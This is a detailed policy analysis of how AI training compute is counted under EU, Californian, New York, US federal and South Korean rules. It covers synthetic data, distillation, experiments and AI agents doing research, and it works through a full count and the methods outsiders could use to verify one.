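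These percentages do not translate directly into operations, because the companies' remaining spending includes synthetic data, which may count as training compute, and because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. Morrison and colleagues suggest that this inefficiency would widen the gap in operations, but it should narrow it, because idle chips perform no operations. The amounts are still large. If Olmo's ratio held for operations and experiments counted, a developer would reach 10^25 FLOP with final runs of about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

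The exclusion covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as research that leads to a more efficient training method. Erben and colleagues leave out discarded branches of development on similar grounds, regarding them as contributions to the field, much like earlier published work. If these experiments counted, identical models would have different totals when one developer ran the experiments and another only read about the technique. The scaling laws behind the threshold also relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it, not to earlier research.

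By this reasoning, the compute used for a failed synthetic data experiment does not count, but the compute used for the rejected samples of a successful one does. If a developer generates a million mathematics problems, finds them useless and deletes them all, the compute used to generate them is left out of the total. If it instead trains on the best 100,000, the compute for the full million counts.

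Whole training runs are harder to classify. AllenAI fine-tuned the larger Olmo 3 model twice, with different learning rates (which set how far each update moves the weights), and merged the results. Each run took about 9,000 GPU-hours, and both should count because both sets of weights went into the model. If AllenAI had kept only the better one, the experts would have left out the other as a discarded branch. But choosing the better of two runs is much like choosing the best 10 of 100 samples. If a developer repeated its reinforcement learning 20 times and released the highest-scoring result, the Commission's reasoning about samples would support counting all 20 runs.

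### When AI agents run the research

The exclusion for lessons learnt by humans is based on the assumption that people read the results of experiments and decide what to do next. At the leading companies, AI now does part of this work. The AI developer Anthropic says its model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August 2026 and has some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). However, the nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

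Read literally, the exclusion no longer applies once an AI agent learns something from an experiment and acts on it, because the compute then helps in a way that does not depend *only* on human learning. The general rule would then count that compute. Because Claude is involved in most of the work, many of Anthropic's experiments might not qualify for the exclusion under this reading.

Anthropic monitored more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time. If 30,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second using a model with 100 billion active parameters, they would use about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That is almost the EU's threshold, not counting the experiments they ran.

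But the reason for the exclusion applies whether a person or an agent learns from the experiment. If an agent discovers a better learning rate, other developers can use it just as if a person had discovered it. Counting the agent's experiment but not the person's would again give identical models different totals. A company could also easily avoid the literal rule by having an employee read a summary of the results before the agents continued.

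Some automated research is closer to training. For example, software might train 1,000 variations of a model, keep the weights of the best ones, vary those and repeat the process until it has a finished model. This is a search like AlphaGo Zero's, but over versions of a model instead of moves. Agents may also write training data, such as the problems a model is trained on during reinforcement learning.

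A better test would be based on what passes from the experiment into the final model. If weights or training data pass into it, the compute should count, including the compute for rejected alternatives. If only a finding that developers could apply to other models does, the compute should not count, whether a person or a machine made the discovery. Many experiments produce both, so providers would still have to make judgements, but they could base these on their records of which weights and data they used, without having to establish who made the discovery.

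## What do American and Korean rules say, and what do they leave unsaid?

California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, a figure that comes from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers near that threshold have much less guidance than those near the EU's. California and New York explain how to count operations in a single sentence, and Korea's AI Basic Act has only a short phrase. The most detailed American text was an export rule that the government dropped before exporters had to comply. It would have counted the training of some parent models, which the European Commission leaves out.

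### California's one sentence on counting

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Because integer operations count, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training in whole-number arithmetic.

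The sentence does not mention generating synthetic data, which, unlike everything on this list, does not change a model's weights. There is still a case for counting it, because lawyers usually read "include" as introducing examples, so the list may be incomplete. The sentence also refers to computing *for* fine-tuning, and a developer that has a model write a million example answers is arguably computing for the fine-tuning that follows.

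The case against seems stronger. Courts tend to read an open-ended list in line with the items it names, and every item here is a form of training. The last item covers modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", and writing a dataset does not modify a model. The basic test also depends on how much computing power a model "was trained using", and in ordinary English that phrase does not cover preparing the training material.

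The list explicitly includes reinforcement learning, and a model cannot learn this way without making attempts, so the compute for those attempts should count. But a developer can do much the same work through fine-tuning, by having the model write all its answers first, discarding the bad ones and training on the rest. Suppose pre-training takes 8.2 × 10^25 operations, writing the answers takes 5 × 10^24 and training on them takes 1.5 × 10^25. If the developer uses reinforcement learning, the total is 1.02 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. Fine-tuning on answers written in advance brings the total under the threshold, to 9.7 × 10^25, on the narrow reading, which excludes the compute for writing them.

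The narrow reading also leaves out the compute used to train a parent model when a student model is trained on the parent's output. The student has new weights, so its developer has not modified a preceding model. If the developer instead removes parts of an existing model and retrains the rest, the result is a modification, and the original training run counts.

Experiments probably fall outside the total because the sentence refers to one original training run. Evaluations are not training, so they fall outside it too. California's wording is less clear about operations that a developer repeats to save memory, which the Commission expressly excludes. A developer could defend either counting them or leaving them out.

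### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a separate test for distilled models. According to a client alert on JD Supra, the Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model a developer made by distilling one of those at a compute cost above $5 million. Distillation meant using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

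Under this clause, a regulator would not have had to decide how much of a parent's compute to attribute to a student. It would have needed to know only that the parent was above the main threshold and that the student cost more than $5 million. The cost condition would have exempted tiny students, whose inclusion is the main objection to Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to cover every student of a parent above the threshold. The clause also covered only one generation of students, since the parent had to meet the main test itself.

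At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause could have covered student models with about a fourteenth of the 10^26 FLOP in the main test. At the same price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost condition for ordinary models would have been harder to meet than the 10^26 condition. The difference would have grown as prices fell and $100 million bought more compute.

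The definition would have excluded students at least as large as their parents, although developers often use an older model's output to train a bigger successor. The phrase "similar capabilities" would also have caused arguments, because a student might match its parent at mathematics but fall well short in everything else.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that an amendment to the RAISE Act removed both the distillation clause and the dollar-cost condition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole earlier article and puts California's counting sentence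 in its place. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Suppose a large company trains a parent with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it for internal use and releases a student trained with 3 × 10^25. The student would cost about $21 million at Heim and Koessler's price, so the original Act would have covered it. Under the amended Act, the student is not a frontier model and needs no transparency report. The company still has duties because of the parent, including sending the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the parent internally. A rival that trained the same student by paying for access to the parent would have no duties unless it had its own frontier model.

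The deletion might also affect how a court reads the remaining sentence. If New York's attorney general argued that a parent model's training compute counts toward a student model's total, the developer could answer that the legislature removed a clause on distillation. California's legislators never removed such a clause from SB 53, so this argument would be weaker there.

### When two companies train one model

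Counting the original training run raises the question of who carried it out. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and releases the weights, and another company fine-tunes it with 1 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the modified model is a frontier model.

The model may still have no frontier developer. The amended New York Act defines one as a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to meet the technical specification. Neither company has used that much, and the definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that each company's use is counted separately. A regulator could reply that the specification itself includes the original training run, so the second company meets it by building on that run.

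That reading serves a sensible purpose, because without it anyone who fine-tuned an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even briefly, would become a frontier developer. The Commission's one-third test serves the same purpose, but this reading is much stricter. A company that starts from another's model must use more than 10^26 operations of its own before the duties apply, however large the original was.

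The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, describes a separate, lower threshold for derived models. If a developer used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, the resulting model would also have been covered. The bill would therefore have reached some modifications that SB 53 seems to miss. It would not have covered the fine-tuned model in the example above, because the original model was below 10^26 operations and the fine-tuning took only 1 × 10^25.

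### The export rule that counted parents

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the new administration announced days before that date that it would rescind the rule.

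The rule defined operations as "mathematical operations used for pre-training and any subsequent training", with fine-tuning as an example. The definition excluded "the collection and curation of the input training data". A technical note showed the arithmetic for a single-layer network, which came to the familiar 6 × N × D. Under the note, exporters were to count the operations that training requires "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", so they would presumably have left out work repeated to save memory.

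Read alone, the definition seems to exclude synthetic data. The Bureau's own introduction to the rule mentions only this exclusion. But the next technical note dealt with data that a model generates, and it contained four instructions:

1. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single generator model, the exporter had to count the operations spent generating that data.
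2. If the generator's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to count the operations spent training the generator.
3. If several unpublished models had generated the data, only the one with the most training operations counted.
4. No training operation counted more than once.

The result depended heavily on what the generator's owner had published. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens generated by a model with 1 trillion active parameters. Training the new model takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and generating the text takes 3 × 10^25. If the generator was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 9 × 10^25.

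| What is public | What the export rule counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the text nor the generator's weights | New model's training, generation and generator's training | 1.56 × 10^26 |
| The generator's weights only | New model's training and generation | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| The text | New model's training | 3.6 × 10^25 |

Only the first total exceeds 10^26. The Commission's method would give 6.6 × 10^25 in that case, because it excludes the generator's training whether or not the weights are public.

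The Bureau's distinction makes sense for export control. If a generator's weights are public, a foreign government can download them and produce similar text, so a licence requirement for the student would protect little. The Bureau used the same argument to exempt closed models less powerful than the best open one. But a safety law has a different aim, and publishing the parent's weights doesn't make the student less capable. A legislator who copied the exemption into a safety law would need another reason for it.

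The 10% condition spared exporters from tracing small datasets, but it also meant that a slight change in training could more than double a model's counted compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, 9% of them on private text from a closed model that took another 9 × 10^25 to train. The total stays at 9 × 10^25. If the share rises to 11%, the total jumps to more than 1.8 × 10^26, even though the company's model would be almost identical. A small dataset like the one DeepSeek generated with R1 would have stayed far below 10%, however much it improved the model.

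The third instruction is hard to interpret. Suppose three closed models each generate data used for 6% of the training operations. On one reading, no generator's training counts, because no single generator passes 10%. On another, the largest generator's training counts, because the three together supply data for 18%. The Bureau made clear that different checkpoints and fine-tuned variants of the same model counted as a single generator, so a developer could not divide the work among near-copies.

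The Bureau also counted the training compute of a parent model's own parents. In its example, model A generates data for models B and C, and both generate data for D. A's training compute counts once toward D's total. Totals would therefore have grown from one generation to the next.

### The 25% test for models built on open ones

The export rule had a separate exemption for closed models that developers built from open ones. The exemption ended when the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or "25 percent of the training ‘operations’", whichever was higher. The Bureau's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25. That looks like a slip, since 25% of the 10^26 threshold is 2.5 × 10^25.

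The text is unclear about whether the 25% refers to the original model's training or to the combined total. The first reading is better. If the percentage applied to the combined total, which is at least 10^26 for any model under this control, it would come to at least 2.5 × 10^25, and the fixed figure could never be the higher of the two.

On that reading, a company that started from an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could add up to 2.5 × 10^25, reaching 1.15 × 10^26, without a licence. If the open model had been trained with 2 × 10^26, the company could add up to 5 × 10^25. Under a purely relative test, a company that built on a small open model would lose the exemption after a modest amount of training. The fixed figure prevented this, but it did not extend the licence requirement to any model below 10^26 operations.

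The rule matters as a precedent because an American regulator was willing to count the compute used for both data generation and a closed parent's training. Erben and colleagues objected that nobody knows what share of a parent's compute to attribute to a student. The Bureau avoided the question by counting all of it once use exceeds a minimum level. This approach is simple to state, but it overstates what many students gain from their parents.

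The precedent is limited because nobody had to apply the rule, so it is unknown whether exporters could have obtained the figures. A company that bought private text from a closed model would have needed to know how many operations went into training that model, and the technical notes gave no alternative if that number was unavailable. The word "curation" would also have been hard to apply, because using a model to grade web pages looks like curation, using one to rewrite them looks like generation, and many developers do both at once.

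### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill in July that has sponsors from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would use the 10^26 threshold and almost the same sentence as the states on how to count compute. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

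Where California and New York refer to "other material modifications", the bill refers to "other substantial modification". It defines a substantial modification of a frontier model as a significant change in how a developer *deploys* it, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That definition suits the bill's disclosure rules but works poorly for counting training compute, since releasing weights uses almost none.

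Suppose a developer finishes a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations and later resumes general training for another 2 × 10^25 without changing how it deploys the model. The later work may not be fine-tuning and does not meet the definition of a substantial modification, so the developer could argue that the total is still 9 × 10^25. The better answer is 1.1 × 10^26, because the model "was trained using" all of those operations, but the bill's definition makes this less certain than it should be. The bill would require the Commerce Department to write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days. Congress could solve the problem more simply by using a different term in the counting sentence.

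The bill's financial tests are wider than its compute test. A large frontier developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. The spending includes training, modification, security and evaluation, and the general word "development" would probably cover experiments and synthetic data too. These costs help determine which companies have the heavier duties, but not which models are frontier models.

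The department could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but not lower it. So if developers came to rely more on synthetic data, and generating it did not count, the department could not lower the threshold to make up for the uncounted operations.

In the *Advanced AI Framework* it published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering developers whose models require more than 10^25 "training FLOP" and who have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion. The scope provisions do not define training FLOP. They recommend that a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and they would let the agency update its guidance, so a counting rule could come later.

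The company then turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the framework's proposals (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls it "an early, private draft". On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published what he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). The public argument has been about the size of the threshold, which the former White House adviser David Sacks considers too low (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

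A threshold of 10^25 would create the same borderline cases in American law that already exist in the EU. The model in the earlier example, trained entirely on text generated by Llama, exceeds 10^25 only if the compute used to generate that text counts, and the most natural reading of "training FLOP" excludes it. The draft would also override some state laws, so a federal definition could decide how compute is counted in California and New York.

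Anthropic's framework addresses distillation as a security problem. The company wants developers to watch for outsiders who extract a model's abilities by training on its answers without permission, and to report them to the government and to one another. The scope provisions would not add the parent's compute to the outsider's total, but the reports might still help a regulator identify student models that are more capable than their own training compute suggests.

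### South Korea's cumulative total

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold, which a presidential decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. The decree also considers how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are, so reaching the threshold does not by itself trigger the duties. A company whose system meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

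The EU's AI Act also uses the word "cumulative", but the word may not cover the same things in both laws. Synthetic data counts in the EU because legislators listed it in a recital, and the Korean Act has no such list. On its own, "cumulative" most naturally means the sum of successive rounds of training, which would include pre-training, fine-tuning and the training of a base model. That reading would leave open whether generating data counts, and it gives little support for counting a parent model's training. The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for detailed rules on carrying out the duties, so it would be the obvious body to answer both questions.

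The Korean threshold also applies to systems, whereas the American and European thresholds apply to models. Suppose a company offers one service that sends each question to the most suitable of three models, each trained separately with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. No model reaches 10^26 FLOP, but together they took 1.2 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues would not add the three figures. The Korean wording could more easily be read as allowing this, although the total would be a poor measure of the capability behind any one answer.

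Because of the extra conditions, a wide count would do less harm in Korea than elsewhere. If it pushed an unremarkable model over 10^26, the condition on advanced technology could still exempt the model. But the extra conditions can't make up for a narrow count. If a highly capable student model fell short of 10^26, the duties would not apply, whatever its risks.

### How developers may read the silence

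Before California and New York settled on their sentence, legislators could already have copied wording that counts synthetic data from the EU's 2024 recital or the federal export rule of January 2025. This is weak evidence that the two states left data generation out on purpose, since their legislators may never have considered the question or read the export rule's technical notes.

In practice, the developer first decides how to count its training compute, and outsiders may never learn how it did so. New York's transparency report must cover matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement listing names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that has never crossed the compute threshold by its own count files neither document, so the attorney general would need some other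 reason to suspect that the company had left something out of the count.

The penalties are another reason to read the rule narrowly, since a court may hesitate to impose them on a company that followed the ordinary meaning of "trained". New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company close to the threshold would be safer calculating the total both ways and complying if either figure exceeds 10^26. This would be a small burden for a smaller developer, whose main duties are to publish a short report and to report serious incidents.

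From 2028, the state office that administers New York's Act must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law. The office could recommend adding one sentence to settle whether the forward passes that produce private training data count.

In the table below, "silent" means that the text neither names the input nor clearly excludes it. The South Korean entries refer to the wording of the Act.

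| Rule | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Generating private synthetic data in advance | Training a parent model | Training a base model | Experiments that yield only lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Counted | Counted | Excluded | Counted | Excluded |
| California, SB 53 | Counted | Silent, probably excluded | Silent, probably excluded | Counted | Silent, probably excluded |
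| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Counted | Silent, probably excluded | Silent, after lawmakers deleted a separate test for students | Counted | Silent, probably excluded |
| US export rule (rescinded) | Counted | Counted above 10% of training operations | Counted above 10% if text and weights were unpublished | Counted, with an exemption for limited additions to open models | Silent |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Counted | Silent | Silent | Counted | Silent |
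| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Silent, probably counted | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Silent, probably counted | Silent | Silent | Silent, probably counted | Silent |

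## How is a full count made, and how far can it be wrong?

The European Commission's guidelines give enough detail to work through a full count. In this example, a hypothetical student model has 30 billion active parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. People wrote 10 trillion of these. The other 5 trillion are private text, which the developer selected from 20 trillion tokens generated by a parent model with 200 billion active parameters. The student then goes through a short round of reinforcement learning in which software checks its answers.

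| Item | Calculation | FLOP | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the text the developer kept | 2 × 200 billion × 5 trillion | 2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the text it discarded | 2 × 200 billion × 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on 20 billion tokens of attempts | 8 × 30 billion × 20 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | Yes |
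| Total | Sum of the lines above | 1.07 × 10^25 | |
| Repeating forward passes to save memory | 2 × 30 billion × 15 trillion | 9 × 10^23 | No |
| Evaluating the student on 50 billion tokens | 2 × 30 billion × 50 billion | 3 × 10^21 | No |
| Experiments that yielded only lessons | From the developer's records | 5 × 10^24 | No |
| Training the parent | 6 × 200 billion × 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |

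The student is 7% over the threshold. The items that its developer may leave out come to nearly four times the total.

The discarded text accounts for more than half of the total and puts it over the threshold. A developer that counted only the samples it kept would get 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. The total would also fall just under 10^25 if the parent had generated slightly less text, 18.2 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, and the developer had kept 27% of them instead of 25%.

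The same student's total can differ by a factor of 17, depending on the rule and on whether the dataset is published. As the guidelines are worded, publishing it would lower the count to 2.7 × 10^24. The Commission's outside experts would reach that figure even if the dataset stayed private. A rule that added the parent's own training, as the abandoned American export rule would have done here, would give about 4.7 × 10^25.

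### Counting by architecture and by hardware

The ledger uses what the Commission calls the architecture-based approach, which works out the operations from the size of the model and the number of tokens. The alternative is to start from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × time in use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. If the developer trained the student for 39 days on 2,048 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation, the result would be 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as in the ledger.

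The number of chips and the running time are easy to establish, but utilisation is not. Erben and colleagues put it at between 20% and 60% for training language models. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes 50% for a model that took 370,000 H100-hours, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same hours would give 2.6 × 10^23 at 20% and 7.9 × 10^23 at 60%. Utilisation is usually lower for generating text than for training. If the parent model in the ledger ran at 10% and the developer applied the training figure of 40%, the developer would report 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP for generation instead of 8 × 10^24.

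The usual way of measuring utilisation also makes the two approaches less independent than they look. Developers compare the number of tokens their chips process per second with the most they could process at peak speed. They calculate that maximum by assuming that each token takes 6 × N operations. Multiplying this utilisation figure by the number of chips, the time and the peak speed therefore returns 6 × N × D. The two estimates will agree even if N is wrong, because one is a rearrangement of the other. An independent check needs a measurement of utilisation that does not depend on the model's size. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that H100 chips already contain counters that track their operations.

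The architecture-based approach can also go wrong if D is miscounted. D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. Counting the dataset only once would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

The short formula mostly leaves out attention, which can add substantially to the compute when inputs are long. The Commission offers the formula for large models, which a footnote defines as those with far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Almost any model meets this definition, because one with a billion parameters would count as large unless its inputs approached 12 billion tokens. The footnote makes sense if the number to compare with the input length is the width of a layer, meaning the length of the list of numbers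 that one layer passes to the next. For a model with a width of 8,000, attention adds roughly 8% to the compute when inputs are 8,000 tokens long and about doubles it at 96,000. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if training comes to rely mainly on inputs of 100,000 tokens or more.

| Computation | Hardware approach | Architecture approach |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over long inputs | Captured if utilisation comes from chip counters | Missed by the short formula |
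| Work repeated to save memory | Captured by chip counters, so the provider must subtract it | Left out, as the rules allow |
| Experiments and evaluations on the same chips | Captured unless the provider logs them separately | Left out unless the provider adds them |
| Text generated on the provider's own chips, then discarded | Captured | Missed unless the provider logged the tokens |
| Text generated on another company's chips | Missed | Captured if the provider knows the generator's active parameters and total tokens |

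Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware approach for regulation because it is simple and reveals little about a model's design. But they acknowledge that it cannot separate techniques that run on the same chips. Providers need to separate them to apply the Commission's list of exclusions. The Frontier Model Forum considers the architecture approach more precise and often preferable, but finds hardware estimates useful for a first assessment. The Commission accepts both and lets providers choose depending on what they are estimating. For the invented student, the most reliable count would combine the formula with logs of every token the parent generated, and use chip records as a check.

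### Number formats

Chips can store numbers in more or fewer bits (higher or lower precision), and they calculate faster with fewer. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. Under the guidelines, providers count all operations equally whatever the precision, so switching to 8-bit numbers shortens a training run without lowering its operation count. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same rule. Erben and colleagues explain that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at different precisions.

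A provider that uses the hardware approach has to use the peak speed for the number format it trained in. If it trained with 8-bit numbers but used the 16-bit speed, it would report half the true figure, unless it had also measured utilisation against the 16-bit speed.

Erben and colleagues do not apply the principle consistently. For experimental networks whose weights are one bit each, they suggest that the 6 in 6 × N × D could fall to as little as 0.16. They get this number by dividing 6 by the energy saving of about 38-fold, but using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations. With their coefficient, training the student in the ledger would count as 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 2.7 × 10^24.

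### How far apart are the two estimates?

Erben and colleagues found an average gap of 1.4 times between the pairs of estimates for 23 models. The standard deviation was 0.68, so some pairs were much further apart. The experts proposed that providers report both estimates and that the regulator compare an average of the two with the threshold.

To average the two estimates, the study's main text specifies the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), but its annex specifies the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the figures differ. For two estimates a factor of 1.4 apart, the choice changes the result by only about 1%, but it matters more when they are further apart. For example, estimates of 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 have a geometric mean just above 10^25 and a harmonic mean below it, at 9.5 × 10^24.

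Averaging is questionable. It works well when each figure is as likely to be too high as too low, but the experts themselves describe the hardware estimate as a natural ceiling, since it usually includes work that should not count. It would be better to find out why the figures differ and correct the wrong one. Averaging could also put a model below the threshold when its true compute is above it. If the hardware estimate for the invented student were too low by a factor of 1.4, at 7.6 × 10^24, either average would be about 9 × 10^24, below the threshold. The Commission did not adopt the proposal, and a provider can use a single method.

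### What the 30% margin allows

The Commission defines its 30% margin as a share "of the reported estimate". A provider that reports 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore stating that the true figure is between about 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. If the true total is 1.07 × 10^25, any reported figure from about 8.2 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 is within the margin. The developer of the invented student model could therefore report a figure on either side of the threshold without breaking the accuracy rule.

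The 30% margin describes how accurate the estimate has to be. The provider must still report the figure it believes, so it cannot subtract 30% from its best estimate. A provider whose estimate is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 cannot rule out that it has crossed the threshold. The guidelines contain no instruction to err on the side of notifying, but a cautious provider would notify or make a more precise estimate.

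Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the parent model. A 10% error in the parent's parameter count changes the total by about 7.5%, compared with about 2.5% for the same error in the student's. If every other line in the ledger were exact, the estimate for generation could be wrong by 40% before the total fell outside the margin.

A single figure can be within 30% of every plausible total only if the highest total is at most 1.86 times the lowest (1.3 divided by 0.7). If the parent belonged to another company and the developer knew only that it had between 100 and 400 billion active parameters, the student's total would be between 6.7 × 10^24 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That range is too wide, because the highest total is about 2.8 times the lowest.

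The Commission's margin is wider than the one the industry proposed for itself. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. That 5% covers only deliberate simplifications, such as ignoring minor parts of the network. The Commission's margin must also cover forecasting errors, because providers make their first estimate before training the model.

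### When does the provider have to notify?

A provider whose estimate before the main run exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the provider keeps monitoring, and the two weeks start when the total passes the threshold or when the provider learns that it will.

When a developer uses a lot of synthetic data, that moment can come before the student's training starts. Suppose the developer of the invented student first expected to keep half of the parent's text. It would have planned to generate 10 trillion tokens, for a total of 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and would have had nothing to report. If it then found it could use only a quarter of the text and decided to generate 20 trillion tokens, the two weeks would start with that decision. But once the parent has generated the text, the developer can read three-quarters of the total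 from its logs and has to forecast only the compute for the student's own training.

Erben and colleagues recommend that a provider notify the regulator when it commits its chips to the final run, which they place between a few days and four weeks before training in different parts of their study. They also recommend a second submission after training and a third when the model is final, because an early notice gives the regulator time to prepare but contains little information about a model that has not yet been trained.

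The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider made it, including any approximations. The invented student model would appear as 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A model at 1.04 × 10^25 would appear as 1.0 × 10^25, which does not seem to exceed the threshold, so providers should compare the unrounded number with the threshold.

The experts would also ask for the number and type of chips, expected utilisation, training time and basic details of the architecture, so the regulator could repeat the calculation. That list suits their own counting rule, which leaves out most synthetic data. To repeat the Commission's calculation, the AI Office would also need the parent model's active parameters and the number of tokens it generated.

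### What could an outsider check?

In April 2026, Ansari found that the rules in the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. None of the three had an independent technical way to confirm them.

This mattered less when nearly all the compute went into one training run. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so an outsider who knew a model's size and number of training tokens could calculate nearly all of the total. For the invented student model, the same calculation gives only a quarter of the total.

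Someone who also had the finished dataset and knew which parent wrote the synthetic part could raise the figure to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The remaining 6 × 10^24 FLOP went into text that the developer may have deleted. This computation puts the student over the threshold, but it leaves no trace in the weights or the training data.

Ansari rates several ways of checking compute by how close they are to being ready for use. The last column of this table shows how they apply to the invented student.

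| Method | Readiness | What it could show here |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Chip time, which sets an upper limit if the developer rents all its chips |
| Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic | Usable now with cooperative customers | The student's training run, but probably not the parent's text generation |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Heavy chip use, but not its purpose |
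| Tamper-resistant operation counters on chips | Needs research and development | Operations performed, but not which model they were for |

Researchers have built software of the second kind that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise their work. Even without disguise, a cloud company using it would have trouble telling when a parent is writing training data, because the parent runs the same forward passes when it answers customers. The company could confirm the compute used to train the student and overlook the larger amount the parent used to write the data.

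On-chip counters would take the longest to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would be another four years before enough chips had them. H100s already contain counters, but these are a weaker substitute because they were designed to find faults and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's control software.

The EU's legal reach is another limit. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need cooperation from other governments or from the cloud companies. A developer could divide its work among several providers, and a cloud company's records are less informative when the developer owns the company. The experts suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for records to prove compliance.

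The experts' simplest check is to compare a provider's hardware and architecture estimates and treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. This would miss the most likely error here, which is leaving out the parent's text. That omission lowers the student's total by only a factor of four, and if the developer made it in both estimates, it would create no gap between them. The experts also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This is more promising, because a student that learned from a strong parent may well stand out. But better methods or carefully chosen human text could equally explain unusual performance, so such performance can justify an inquiry but can't show how much compute was left out.

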